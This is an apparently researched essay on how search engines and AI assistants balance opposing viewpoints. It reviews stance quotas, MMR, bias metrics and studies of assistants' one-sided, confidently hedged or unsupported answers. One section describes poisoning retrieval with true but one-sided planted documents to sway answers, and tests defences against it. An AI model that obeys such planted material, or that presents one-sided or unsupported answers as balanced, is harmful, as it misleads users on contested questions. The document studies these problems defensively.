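Choose the five documents with the highest total relevance, subject to: for = 2, against = 2, neutral = 1

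The software looks through the 20 most relevant documents and takes the highest-ranked ones of each stance until the quota is full. If it is short of one stance, it continues down to rank 50. It then fills any remaining places by relevance, regardless of stance. The rule has no λ to adjust, so nobody has to decide how much relevance to give up for more variety. The number of documents for each stance still has to be chosen, though, and equal numbers may be wrong for some questions.

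A quota also needs a stance classifier, a program that labels a document as for, against or neutral on a given question. Yang and colleagues adapted an existing language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it only on topics that weren't in its training data, which is the right test for a search engine because people can search for anything. It scored 0.889 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. It was best at recognising neutral documents, and most of its mistakes were between "for" and "against".

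Labelling 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor and almost a second on an ordinary processor. Neither delay would matter much in an assistant that takes six seconds to write an answer, but users of a search engine would notice a one-second delay.

### One-sided documents that are all true

Yang and colleagues wanted to defend AI systems against a kind of manipulation that fact-checking can't catch. Someone who wants to influence an assistant's answers about compulsory voting, for example, can add a batch of accurate documents that all argue for the same side, which relevance ranking can then bring into the assistant's search results.

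The researchers wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. For each topic, a language model produced seven short documents in favour and seven against, based on material from ProCon.org. Two people checked 252 of these documents and, after resolving doubtful cases, judged every one to be one-sided and supported by its sources. The researchers then added either all the supporting documents or all the opposing ones to a collection of about 52,000 others. These additions made up about 19% of the ProCon documents on an average topic.

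Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from five documents, and another model classified each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). An average of −0.325 means that opposing answers outnumbered supporting ones by 32.5 percentage points. The debiasing prompt in the table is a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

| How the system chose the five documents | Average stance with "against" documents added | Average stance with "for" documents added |
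|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | −0.325 | +0.373 |
| Relevance alone, with the debiasing prompt | −0.291 | +0.256 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | −0.234 | +0.330 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | −0.148 | +0.197 |
| Quota of 2 + 2 + 1 | +0.038 | +0.153 |
| Quota of 2 + 2 + 1, with the debiasing prompt | +0.019 | +0.024 |

The quota had a much larger effect than the prompt, which makes sense because an instruction to weigh both sides can't supply arguments missing from the documents. MMR also helped. The quota was clearly better than MMR when the researchers had added opposing documents. When they had added supporting ones, the gap was only 0.043, with an uncertainty range from a small advantage for MMR to a fairly large one for the quota.

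MMR selected slightly fewer of the added "against" documents than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), but its answers leaned further against. Keeping out the planted documents was therefore not enough, because genuine documents can also all argue the same way, and MMR doesn't check for this. The comparison is a little unfair to MMR because it could choose only from the top 20 documents, while the quota could go down to rank 50, and nobody had tuned MMR's λ for the task.

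An average lean near zero doesn't show that any single answer was balanced, because opposite leans can cancel out, as in the audits of Google and Bing. This matters more without an attack, because the average was then only +0.043 with relevance ranking alone and almost the same, +0.033, with both the quota and the prompt.

For this case, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the answers on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. With the quota and prompt, coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 3.995 to 4.505, and relevance rose from 4.719 to 4.876. Accuracy and support from the sources each fell by less than 0.04, which could easily be chance. Two people who rated a sample of about 50 pairs also found better coverage, but their ratings showed smaller gains of 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.74 in GPT-5.4's ratings of the same pairs.

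This suggests that opposing views needn't make an answer less relevant to the question. It doesn't show that the documents were equally relevant, because the raters judged only the finished answers. The researchers also didn't rate the quota without the prompt, so the prompt may explain part of the result.

### Measured costs in relevance

Chen and Choi applied MMR to the top 100 passages retrieved for each contentious question in BERDS. They tested eight combinations of retrieval system and collection, and tuned λ on a separate set of questions. The share of questions for which the top five passages covered every listed answer rose in four combinations and fell in four. Precision, here the share of passages expressing any listed answer, fell in all eight.

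The losses were mostly small. In the best case, full coverage rose from 30.6% to 33.6% of questions while precision fell from 55.3% to 54.4%, which seems a good trade. In the worst case, both fell, coverage from 3.9% to 2.6% and precision from 11.0% to 8.2%. Chen and Choi suggest that MMR gained so little because passages that differ in content don't necessarily differ in viewpoint.

Query expansion worked better. GPT-4 wrote several possible answers to each question, and the system searched for each answer separately, then built the final list by taking the top passages from each search in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations, and precision rose in five. This method uses the narrow search effect to the reader's advantage by combining searches that lean in opposite directions. However, a language model must generate the positions in advance, and the system doesn't search separately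 for any position the model leaves out.

Brouillette and colleagues show how quickly relevance can fall as λ is lowered in MMR. Their main test used questions that need two particular documents to answer. Ordinary ranking put 74.8% of the needed documents in the top five. With MMR, the share was 74.1% at a λ of 0.9, 69.2% at 0.7, 55.6% at 0.5 and 45.3% at 0.3. A developer who turned MMR on at 0.5 without testing it could therefore lose about a quarter of the needed documents that ordinary ranking would have found. On Touché, another collection built around arguments, the relevance score fell from 25.2 to 10.9 at the same setting.

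MMR helped when the collection contained many near-copies. When researchers added many duplicates with their sentences reordered, ordinary ranking filled its places with repeats and its coverage of the needed documents fell to 52.7%, while MMR's coverage was 74.9%. If dozens of local newspapers printed the same press release about compulsory voting, MMR could likewise remove most of the copies and make room for other pages, some of which might disagree with the release.

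Brouillette and colleagues recommend using such methods only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires. This rule is sensible for their questions, but it wouldn't detect a one-sided list. Five essays in favour of compulsory voting can differ enough in content to count as distinct, so the rule could leave the list unchanged. The researchers also say their conclusions don't extend to searches where breadth is valuable in itself. Their results are a good reason not to rely on MMR for opposing views, but they don't show that adding opposing views would greatly reduce relevance.

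An operator could also demote slanted pages without adding anything from the other side. Menzner and Leidner, in *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, combine each article's relevance with a score for how biased its language is:

BiasRank score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × (1 − bias)

They planted 85 Fox News articles in a collection of about 1.3 million Reuters documents and ran 40 queries. With λ at 0.5 and a standard keyword-based ranking, the share of relevant articles in the top ten fell by 13.3%, while the share containing any biased sentences fell by 65.6%. With λ at 0.75, the biased articles disappeared from the top ten, but relevance fell by 34.4%. The same software both demoted the articles and measured the remaining bias, which makes the method look more effective than it is. Measured by the planted articles alone, bias in the top ten fell by 41.3% with λ at 0.5.

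BiasRank suits someone who wants plain news reports. It would do badly by Mill's standard, because it pushes down the committed, forceful essays that he wanted people to read. Menzner and Leidner wonder whether a balanced mix of slanted and neutral stories would serve some readers better.

### When software misreads a stance

Ranking rules based on stance depend on accurate stance labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the quota selected four documents in favour and none against for a question on whether people prefer digital voting methods, although the labels showed a balance of two for, two against and one neutral. The two mislabelled documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier did not identify the target of the criticism, and words like "disaster" seem to have caused the error. All four supporting documents were planted, one more than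 relevance ranking alone would have let in.

At least one of the five chosen documents was mislabelled for 31% of the questions when the researchers had added supporting documents, and for 23% when they had added opposing ones. With opposing documents added, and with the quota but no prompt, answers leaned towards the planted side by 0.143 on questions with a mislabelled document and away from it by 0.094 on the rest. The two groups contained different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

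A retrieval system could avoid the separate classifier if it could search for one side directly. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether existing models can do this when the query includes an instruction such as "find statements rejecting" a claim. The three models mostly couldn't, and even with the best one, 39.7% of the results were on the right subject but took the wrong side. If a collection held equal numbers of arguments for and against, about half the results would take the wrong side with a model that ignored the instruction. Adding a slower model that reads the query and each document together reduced the error only to 38.5%.

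Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share of results that took the requested side on the wrong subject from 5.6% to 12.9%. The model now gave more weight to words like "rejecting" and less to what was being rejected. Someone looking for the case against compulsory voting might therefore get arguments against compulsory military service. Sparacino and colleagues report that more varied training examples reduced this problem in sufficiently powerful models.

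These errors are worse than an ordinary ranking mistake if the engine also tells users that its list covers both sides, because a reader who then finds only supporting pages may conclude that nobody has a serious objection.

### When a side is missing or weak

Re-ranking can't add a page that the system never retrieved. In Yang and colleagues' test, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50 for some questions about selling birth control over the counter and about standardised testing, so the software filled the fifth place by relevance. One birth-control question got three documents in favour and two against, and the answer came out in favour even though every label was correct and no document had been planted. The quota failed like this in only 10 of 420 cases, but ProCon.org exists to publish arguments on both sides. A less familiar proposal might have no opposing pages.

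Searching more widely can help, since the views missing from the top five in Chen and Choi's tests were usually somewhere in the collection. An engine that runs extra searches for the missing side will often find something, but it may not be worth reading.

In the xQuAD example, after A1 has taken first place, any opposing page with a relevance above about 0.62 beats A2, which has 0.88. The method would therefore choose a fairly poor opposing essay over an excellent supporting one. A quota can sacrifice even more relevance because it sets no minimum, so it would include the only opposing page even if that page ranked 50th. For compulsory voting, the loss of relevance is probably modest, since good writers have argued both sides for decades. For Barack Obama's birthplace, a rule with two places for each answer would include two pages with the false claim that he was born in Kenya, however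 far down the list they were.

A guaranteed place is also an obvious target for propagandists. The quota limits how many pages a campaign can get onto the list, but if one side has published very little on a question, a single new page could take a reserved place. Yang and colleagues' classifier wouldn't prevent this, because it identifies a document's stance and doesn't check whether its claims are true.

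An operator could reduce the danger by filling reserved places only with pages that meet a minimum standard of relevance and reliability, and by returning a place to the ordinary ranking when no page qualifies. A strong essay against compulsory voting would pass, but a page about a Kenyan birth certificate shouldn't. The quota would then limit how one-sided the list can be when good opposing pages exist, and the operator would have to judge the quality of sources as well as their stance.

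## What changes when the user gets one written answer instead of a list

A reader who gets ten links can at least scan the headlines and notice if they all take the same side. An AI assistant reads the pages for her and returns a few paragraphs, which can leave out a view that appeared in the results. Many people get such answers without asking for them. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (Furuta, 2026), a Japanese newsletter, cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 54% of people across six countries had seen an AI-written answer in a search engine during the previous week.

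### Reptiles as pets

Search engines were already showing single answers before they could generate their own text. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one page and puts in a box above the ordinary results. In January 2018, Google acknowledged in a blog post that its snippets could contradict each other. A search for "are reptiles good pets" brought up a passage in favour of reptiles, and "are reptiles bad pets" brought up one against, though both searchers presumably wanted to know what reptiles are like to keep. This is an extreme case of the narrow search effect, because the box has no second result to correct the first. Google said it was considering showing more than one response.

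Bing had begun showing multi-perspective answers a few weeks earlier, as Coghlan and colleagues mention. Each answer was a box of passages from websites that disagreed, so the reader saw each side's original words with a link to the source. A written answer usually merges both sides into one text, and the reader has to trust the software that merged them.

Google's AI Overviews now appear in the same place at the top of the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that some kinds of query trigger them much less often than others, and attributed this to editorial choices that Google doesn't disclose. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which collected results for 1,508 questions about babies and pregnancy, found that Google sometimes put an overview in a page's code but hid it from the user. Google therefore withholds AI answers fairly often, although the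 lack of an answer from AI Mode about the 2020 election was an unusual case.

### Where a view can drop out

Suppose someone asks an assistant "should voting be compulsory?" The assistant writes its own search queries. If it searches for "compulsory voting effect on turnout", it will probably find a lot of supporters' material, because higher turnout is their best argument. If it also searches for "objections to compulsory voting", it will find opponents' material too. Writing its own queries could remove the narrow search effect, since the assistant doesn't have to search in the user's words. It could also introduce a slant that the user's question didn't have.

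Assistants differ a great deal in what they look up. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls and mostly searched for the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for nearly everything. A voter who wanted to compare policies would have got more from GPT's searches than from Claude's, but the question didn't indicate which kind of help she wanted.

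An assistant can retrieve only the pages it has access to. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki during Japan's general election in February. They created 36,300 imaginary voters and asked five models, all with web search, which party each voter should support. When the voters had left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. When given no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats.

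Hall and Miyazaki blame the limited sources available to the models. Japan's main news organisations block AI companies' crawlers, largely because of copyright concerns, while the Communist Party's newspaper is free for anyone to read. The party's websites were among the sources the models cited most. Citations can't fully establish the cause, because a model might choose a party first and then look for pages about it. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, no re-ranking rule could fix the problem, because the missing articles never reached the ranking.

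The language of the question also affects what an assistant finds. Furuta's newsletter reports a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs that tested nine models on 15 questions about disputes between China and Japan, in three languages. The models had to answer yes or no and list their sources. Their answers matched the Chinese government's position 16.8% of the time in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. When asked in English whether the Japanese government's view of history showed a revival of militarism, the models answered "yes" 62.2% of the time. Chinese state media were among their leading sources, and only 2.2% of the answers cited a Japanese government website. Forcing a yes or no rules out a balanced reply, so these figures exaggerate how one-sided an ordinary answer would be and are better evidence of which sources the models use.

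After retrieval, the assistant usually takes only a few passages from each page. An encyclopedia article on compulsory voting may give both sides equal length, but if the passage that best matches the query comes from the section on turnout, the objections later in the article are left out. Labelling the article "neutral" wouldn't reveal this. Even when the model receives passages from both sides, its answer may give them unequal space. It might include four sentences on turnout and then add that "some critics disagree", without saying why.

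The citations come last, and they may not reflect what the assistant read. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, about a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news, and it almost never cited campaigns or governments. GPT's users were therefore more likely to get a link to the candidates' own words, which is closer to what Mill wanted. Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when they answered the same question on the same day, so an audit of one assistant is of little use for judging the others. Miyazaki and Thompson sorted sources by type and didn't record which side each source took, so their results can't show whether any model favoured a party.

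### A cautious tone and a missing side

An answer can sound balanced even when all its sources are on one side. Suppose an assistant has read five pages in favour of compulsory voting, one of which has a section called "common objections answered". It could write that "supporters say it raises turnout, while opponents worry about personal freedom", and a reader would reasonably take this for a fair summary. But the assistant got the opponents' worry from a supporter who went on to dismiss it. Ten links to campaign groups in favour would have been less misleading, because the reader could have seen who the sources were.

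*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured tone and content separately. It put 168 debate questions from ProCon.org to nine public AI search systems in August 2025. Some answered after a quick search, while others were "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and rated how confident the whole answer sounded. The table gives the results for the deep research tools and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

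| System | One-sided answers | Answers both one-sided and strongly confident | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

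Copilot is the clearest example of a cautious tone hiding a one-sided answer. Nearly all its answers were one-sided, but none of those sounded strongly confident, so a reader who took hedging as a sign of fairness would have been wrong almost every time.

An answer counts as "one-sided" unless it contains at least one statement for and one against, so a purely factual answer with no arguments counts as one-sided. This may account for part of Copilot's score, since only 13.2% of its statements were relevant to the question. But an answer with thirty statements in favour and one against does not count as one-sided. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how often a side was completely absent, and they don't measure how evenly the other answers were balanced.

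The questions were also slanted. One was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a person who asks that has, in a sense, requested one side. On Grimmelmann's adviser theory, an assistant might be right to supply it. But Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's deep research tool could give one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same debate. This is the same problem as in the reptile example, except that each searcher now gets a long report with citations, which looks much more like an impartial investigation than a snippet did. Newer models may do better on these questions.

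The last column of the table shows that every system except GPT-5's deep research tool made most of its relevant statements without support from any page it listed. An operator could therefore retrieve a balanced set of pages and still publish an answer that used little of their content.

### How far the sources determine the answer

Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested how closely answers follow what a system retrieves. Their paper, also called *Beyond Relevance*, is unrelated to the study by Zhao and colleagues. They combined 15 retrieval systems with several ways of writing an answer, and checked how many of the important facts on each topic appeared in the retrieved documents and then in the finished answer.

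For complex requests, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, depending on how the system wrote its answers, so differences in the documents accounted for about 7% to 31% of the variation in the answers. The measure used here gives credit for new facts near the top of the list and little credit for repeats. An ordinary relevance score for the same documents predicted almost nothing, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.14. For short questions, which a single good document can often answer, relevance did nearly as well as coverage.

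This strongly supports the view that an assistant needs a varied set of documents and not just the ten most relevant ones, but it also suggests that variety in the documents isn't enough. The link was weakest in systems that kept searching. When Samuel and colleagues compared the 15 retrieval systems by their average scores on complex requests, the correlation was 0.81 for a method that searched once and 0.29 for one that repeatedly looked for gaps and wrote new queries to fill them. The second kind of system can partly make up for poor retrieval, which is good for users, but auditors can learn much less about its answers from the search results.

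But Samuel and colleagues counted facts, not stances. An answer about compulsory voting could include every important fact about turnout, fines and enforcement and still leave out the argument that people have a right not to vote.

### Chatbots compared with web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the range of claims in chatbots' answers with the range on the web. For each of 155 topics, they gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts, such as "write me an essay about democracy". Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. To represent the web, they took up to 40 top Google results for each topic.

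Their measure of diversity comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a habitat. If p is each claim's share of the total, then:

diversity = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

If four claims about compulsory voting each make up a quarter of the total, the diversity is 4. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to about 2.6, even though all four still appear. The measure therefore gives a chatbot a lower score if it mentions an objection only rarely, which a simple count of claims wouldn't do.

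Web search had an average diversity score of 3,110, at least 18.7% higher than any model's. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. Letting models retrieve web pages raised their diversity by about 70% on average. Most families of models had become more diverse with each generation, but larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

The study compares 200 answers with 40 web pages, far more than one person would read, so it doesn't show that somebody who switches from Google to a chatbot loses a sixth of the views. A user might read one answer instead of two pages, and the study didn't measure which of those contains more. A wide range of claims also doesn't guarantee a range of stances. The result is more worrying for society as a whole. If millions of people ask about the same topic, the answers they get will together contain less than the web does, and an uncommon argument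 may reach hardly anyone.

### DIVERGE

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, asked models the same open-ended question ten times and measured how much the answers differed. Unlike Wright and colleagues, they found that ordinary retrieval made answers more alike. The results probably differ because Wright and colleagues' 200 wordings each matched different passages, while a repeated question keeps retrieving the same ones. Re-ranking the documents for variety, shuffling them and searching with several queries helped only slightly, because the models kept writing much the same answer from different material.

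DIVERGE, the system they built in response, makes the model look for a new viewpoint each time:

1. It writes an ordinary answer from retrieved pages and summarises the viewpoints in it.
2. It compares these with everything it has covered so far and names a viewpoint that is missing.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint and retrieves pages from the web.
4. It re-ranks the pages with an extended version of MMR, which penalises resemblance to pages from earlier rounds as well as to those already chosen in this one.
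5. It writes an answer from the new viewpoint, revises it so that it still addresses the original question, and starts again from step 2.

On compulsory voting, the first answer might be about turnout. The second round could look for the argument that people have a right not to vote, and the third for the effect of fines on poor households. Unlike a stance quota, the method doesn't need a list of sides in advance, so it might find a position that doesn't fit under "for" or "against".

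Hu and colleagues tested DIVERGE with four models on 100 questions from each of two collections, one about political and social issues. DIVERGE's answers were roughly twice as varied as those from asking a model ten times without retrieval, and their average quality was less than 2% lower. A language model judged the quality, and Hu and colleagues say its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. In a sample of 30 poor answers, 40% partly strayed from what the user wanted and 30% were too general to be much use.

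This is a promising way to find missing views, but it doesn't yet give one reader a balanced answer. Ten different one-sided answers would score higher for variety than ten identical answers that each set out both sides. Someone who asks once and reads only the answer about turnout gains nothing from the other nine. An operator would have to combine the answers into one text, which could lose views again, or display two or three of them side by side, much as Bing did in 2017. Either approach would take several rounds of searching and writing for each question.

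### Talking to a chatbot

The format may also change what people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans do research for a short essay on universal health care, student debt or federal funding for cities that limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All searched the same 47 documents, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

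Search engine users entered queries that fitted their existing opinion only 1.5 percentage points more often than queries that went against it. With the chatbots, the difference was 15 to 16 points, and providing links didn't reduce it. People's messages to the chatbots were longer and more opinionated than search keywords, and one participant complained about "greedy" colleges mid-question. A conversation therefore includes more of the user's opinion, which can strengthen the narrow search effect.

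But the slanted questions did limited harm. People's opinions didn't shift towards their own side any more with the chatbots than with the search engine, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. Afterwards, though, chatbot users agreed more with a new article that shared their view than with one that opposed it, by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for people who had used the search engine. Both chatbots had balanced documents and instructions to stay neutral, which may be why their users' essays were no more one-sided.

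A second experiment, with 223 people, removed that protection for some users by giving them a chatbot that shared their opinion. The lean in their queries grew to 43 points, compared with 16 among users of the neutral chatbot. Yet they didn't rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. People whose chatbot disagreed with them did notice its bias. GPT-4 is now an old model, but this finding is mainly about people. It means user complaints are a poor way to find out whether an assistant tells people what they want to hear.

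### What a written answer can do better

The comparison so far has assumed that people use the list well, which is a little unfair to written answers, but in the zoo experiment few people opened the sixth result. A voter who would have read one essay in favour of compulsory voting and stopped is better off with three paragraphs that explain the cases for and against. She doesn't have to suspect that something is missing, choose an article she expects to dislike, or read a second page.

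Sharma and colleagues recognised this advantage before they ran their study. Their search engine users opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, while chatbot users never had to choose which articles to open. Chatbot users can still give opposing views less attention, which is a milder form of avoidance than not opening the page at all. They spent about 117 seconds on replies that supported their opinion and 79 seconds on replies that opposed it.

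Some evidence suggests that people use opposing material in a written answer. When the chatbot argued against people's opinions, the share of sentences in their essays supporting their own side exceeded the share opposing it by 16 percentage points, compared with 35 points for the neutral chatbot. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and their stated opinions hardly changed. Still, being able to write down the other side's reasons is a fair test of the knowledge that Mill cared about.

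An operator can also control a written answer more directly than a list. In Yang and colleagues' tests, choosing documents from each side before the model wrote brought answers close to neutral on average. The operator can also instruct the model to give each side's best argument, with a link to someone who believes it. The link matters because even a fair summary is the assistant's version of someone else's case, and readers can use the link to check whether that person said it.

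The same control makes mistakes more serious. A bad page in a list of ten appears alongside nine others, but a written answer can be based on that page alone. Furuta mentions a BBC reporter, Thomas Germain, who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating it as fact. Nobody had written anything to contradict him, so a rule to look for opposing pages would have turned up none.

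A reader who doubts an answer can ask "what is the case against?", which is easier than composing a new search and sorting through the results. This is probably the best thing about the conversational format for anyone who wants to leave it to users to seek out other views. But she still has to think to ask, and in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, people more often used their questions to get support for what they already believed.

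## Which standard of balance could apply, and who may impose it

An operator that reserves places for each side of a question, or instructs an assistant to cover both, must first decide how much space each side should get. People who agree that a list is one-sided may still want very different lists in its place. The company, its users or a government could make the choice.

### One question, five lists

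Suppose a country is debating compulsory voting, and many people there search for "does compulsory voting raise turnout". In this invented case, 70% of the public think it does and 30% think it doesn't. Political scientists split 95 to 5, and web pages on the subject split 80 to 20.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far a list is from each of these splits. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share that moves multiplied by how far it moves. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the two answers are 2 apart. For a list with five pages on each side to match public opinion, 20% of its pages would have to move from "no" to "yes", so its distance from public opinion is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. To match the experts, 45% would have to move, a distance of 0.9.

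| Standard | Top ten (yes / no) | Distance from public opinion | Distance from expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 / 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Public opinion | 7 / 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Available web pages | 8 / 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expert opinion | 9 / 1 or 10 / 0 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reverse of the available pages | 2 / 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The list with nine pages for "yes" is as far from public opinion as the evenly divided list, but in the opposite direction. Somebody has to choose what balance to aim for before anyone can use these distances to judge which list is best.

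Expert opinion is also only a rough stand-in for the evidence. If 19 out of 20 political scientists think compulsory voting raises turnout, it doesn't follow that one page in 20 should deny it. An operator who follows the evidence cares more about which answer comes first, and whether the results describe the dissent accurately, than about the exact share of pages on each side. A count of experts would be irrelevant to the question "should voting be compulsory", because their training gives them no special authority over whether voting is a duty.

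### Whose opinions a collection contains

Amazon researchers Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue for the public-opinion standard on questions about what people think. They contrast asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. Reading more documents should make a system more certain of the tax rate. But business owners disagree about tax policy, so reading more documents should give the system a better picture of that disagreement.

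The researchers built a system called O-RAG to show that search can retrieve a mix of opinions close to that of the whole collection. Before anyone searches, a language model splits each document by topic and records the opinion it expresses on each one. A hotel review that praises the pool and complains about breakfast would become two entries. They tested the system on a sellers' forum and on reviews of three hotels. The gap between the opinions it retrieved and those in the whole collection, measured by Wasserstein distance, was 18% smaller than with ordinary retrieval for the forum and 24% to 48% smaller for the hotels. Five of their colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum without knowing which system had written which, and preferred O-RAG's 79% of the time.

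These results are encouraging for shopping and travel, but the researchers tested no political questions and chose topics on which they already knew opinions were mixed. They also propose more than O-RAG does, namely that the finished answer should give readers an accurate impression of the range of opinion and that the system shouldn't represent any demographic group much worse than the others. They didn't measure readers' impressions, and O-RAG covered fewer categories of seller than ordinary retrieval, although it covered more when only on-topic documents were counted.

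The proposal uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares how far each opinion has to move, while the experiments use the simpler version in the table above. The evenly divided list is 0.4 from public opinion under the simpler version and about 0.89 under the squared one. Both versions put lists in the same order when there are only two stances, but a rule that set a maximum distance of 0.5 would allow this list under the simpler version and forbid it under the squared one.

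A more serious problem is that Agrawal and colleagues estimate public opinion from the document collection itself. In the turnout example, the public divides 70 to 30 but the web divides 80 to 20, so their method would aim for eight pages to two. If an ordinary search engine returned seven and three, it would match the public exactly, yet their measure would count a move to eight and two as an improvement. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may be a biased sample. On political questions it probably will be, since supporters of a change seem to write more than its opponents, and a single campaign can easily publish a hundred pages.

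An operator could use opinion polls instead, but pollsters have never asked most of the questions that people type into search engines. The operator would also have to decide whose opinion counts. On compulsory voting, for example, it could count the opinions of citizens, people who currently vote, or everyone who uses the search engine.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider the worry that their approach would amplify fringe views. They reply that the goal is "transparent representation proportional to prevalence", so a rare view would get little space. This works for a small fringe, since a view held by 1% of people would usually get no place in a top ten. But proportional representation doesn't help when a false belief is common. The three pages denying that compulsory voting raises turnout would still appear, however strong the evidence against them was.

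### Where the pages are on the list

All of these standards count pages, but readers pay most attention to the first few. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted measures that computer scientists had developed to check whether rankings treat groups of people fairly. The simplest compares the share of one viewpoint at each point down the list with its share of the whole list:

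bias = (1 / Z) × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of |share in the top i − share in the whole list| / log₂(i + 1)

Here N is the number of pages and Z is the largest total that any ordering of those pages could produce, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives more weight to pages near the top of the list.

The list with eight pages for "yes" and two for "no" scores about 0.25 if the "no" pages are third and eighth, 0.44 if they are ninth and tenth, and 1, the worst possible score, if they are first and second. The measure therefore gives a worse score for bias when the minority's pages are at the top than when they are at the bottom. Mill would have objected to this, because he wanted to encourage minority opinions.

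The measure also detects no bias in a list of ten "yes" pages, because the share of "no" pages is zero at every rank. It tests only whether a page's viewpoint affects its position among the retrieved pages, so it is a poor standard of balance for a short list. It would be more useful on the several hundred pages that an engine considers for a query, where it could help show whether a slant came from the supply of pages or from the ranking.

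*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) presents measures for news recommendation software that weight each item by 1 divided by its rank, so the second item counts half as much as the first and the tenth counts a tenth as much. A list of five "yes" pages followed by five "no" pages gives the "yes" side 78% of the total weight. Alternating the two, with "yes" first, still gives it 61%. An operator could make the sides almost equal by putting a "yes" page first, "no" pages in the next five places and the other four "yes" pages at the bottom.

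That list looks odd, and the weights may be too steep for search. Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention that a gentler logarithmic discount, which Draws and colleagues used, may suit people who are looking for something in particular and so scroll further. In the zoo experiment, the sixth result attracted about 27% as many readers as the first, roughly halfway between the 17% that RADio's weights would predict and the 36% that the gentler ones would.

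RADio then compares the weighted mix with a reference, such as all the articles available, and gives a score from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones. Whether a score is good depends on which of Helberger's theories of democracy an organisation adopts. In the turnout example, where the available pages split eight to two, the target would be eight to two under the participatory theory, five to five under the deliberative theory, and two to eight under the critical theory. The liberal theory sets no target for viewpoints.

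Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't necessarily better. Against the web's 80 to 20 split, a list that gives each side equal weight scores about 0.27, while a list of only "yes" pages scores about 0.33. An operator told to score at least 0.25 could comply by removing the minority view. The measure also ignores how far apart viewpoints are, so it treats two neighbouring left-wing parties as if they differed as much as the far left and the far right. The Wasserstein distance avoids this if someone can place the viewpoints on a scale.

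Both measures depend on labels that people or software supply. In a trial of RADio on Microsoft's news data, the software treated a person named in an article as a minority voice if it couldn't find a Wikipedia page for them. That test would count a little-known banker as a minority voice, but not a famous campaigner for disabled voters. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call their software an imperfect approximation, which seems fair.

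### Asking each side whether an answer is fair

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would test an answer's balance by surveying people on each side rather than counting pages. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), he proposes a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". When someone asks about a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. He compares the standard to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

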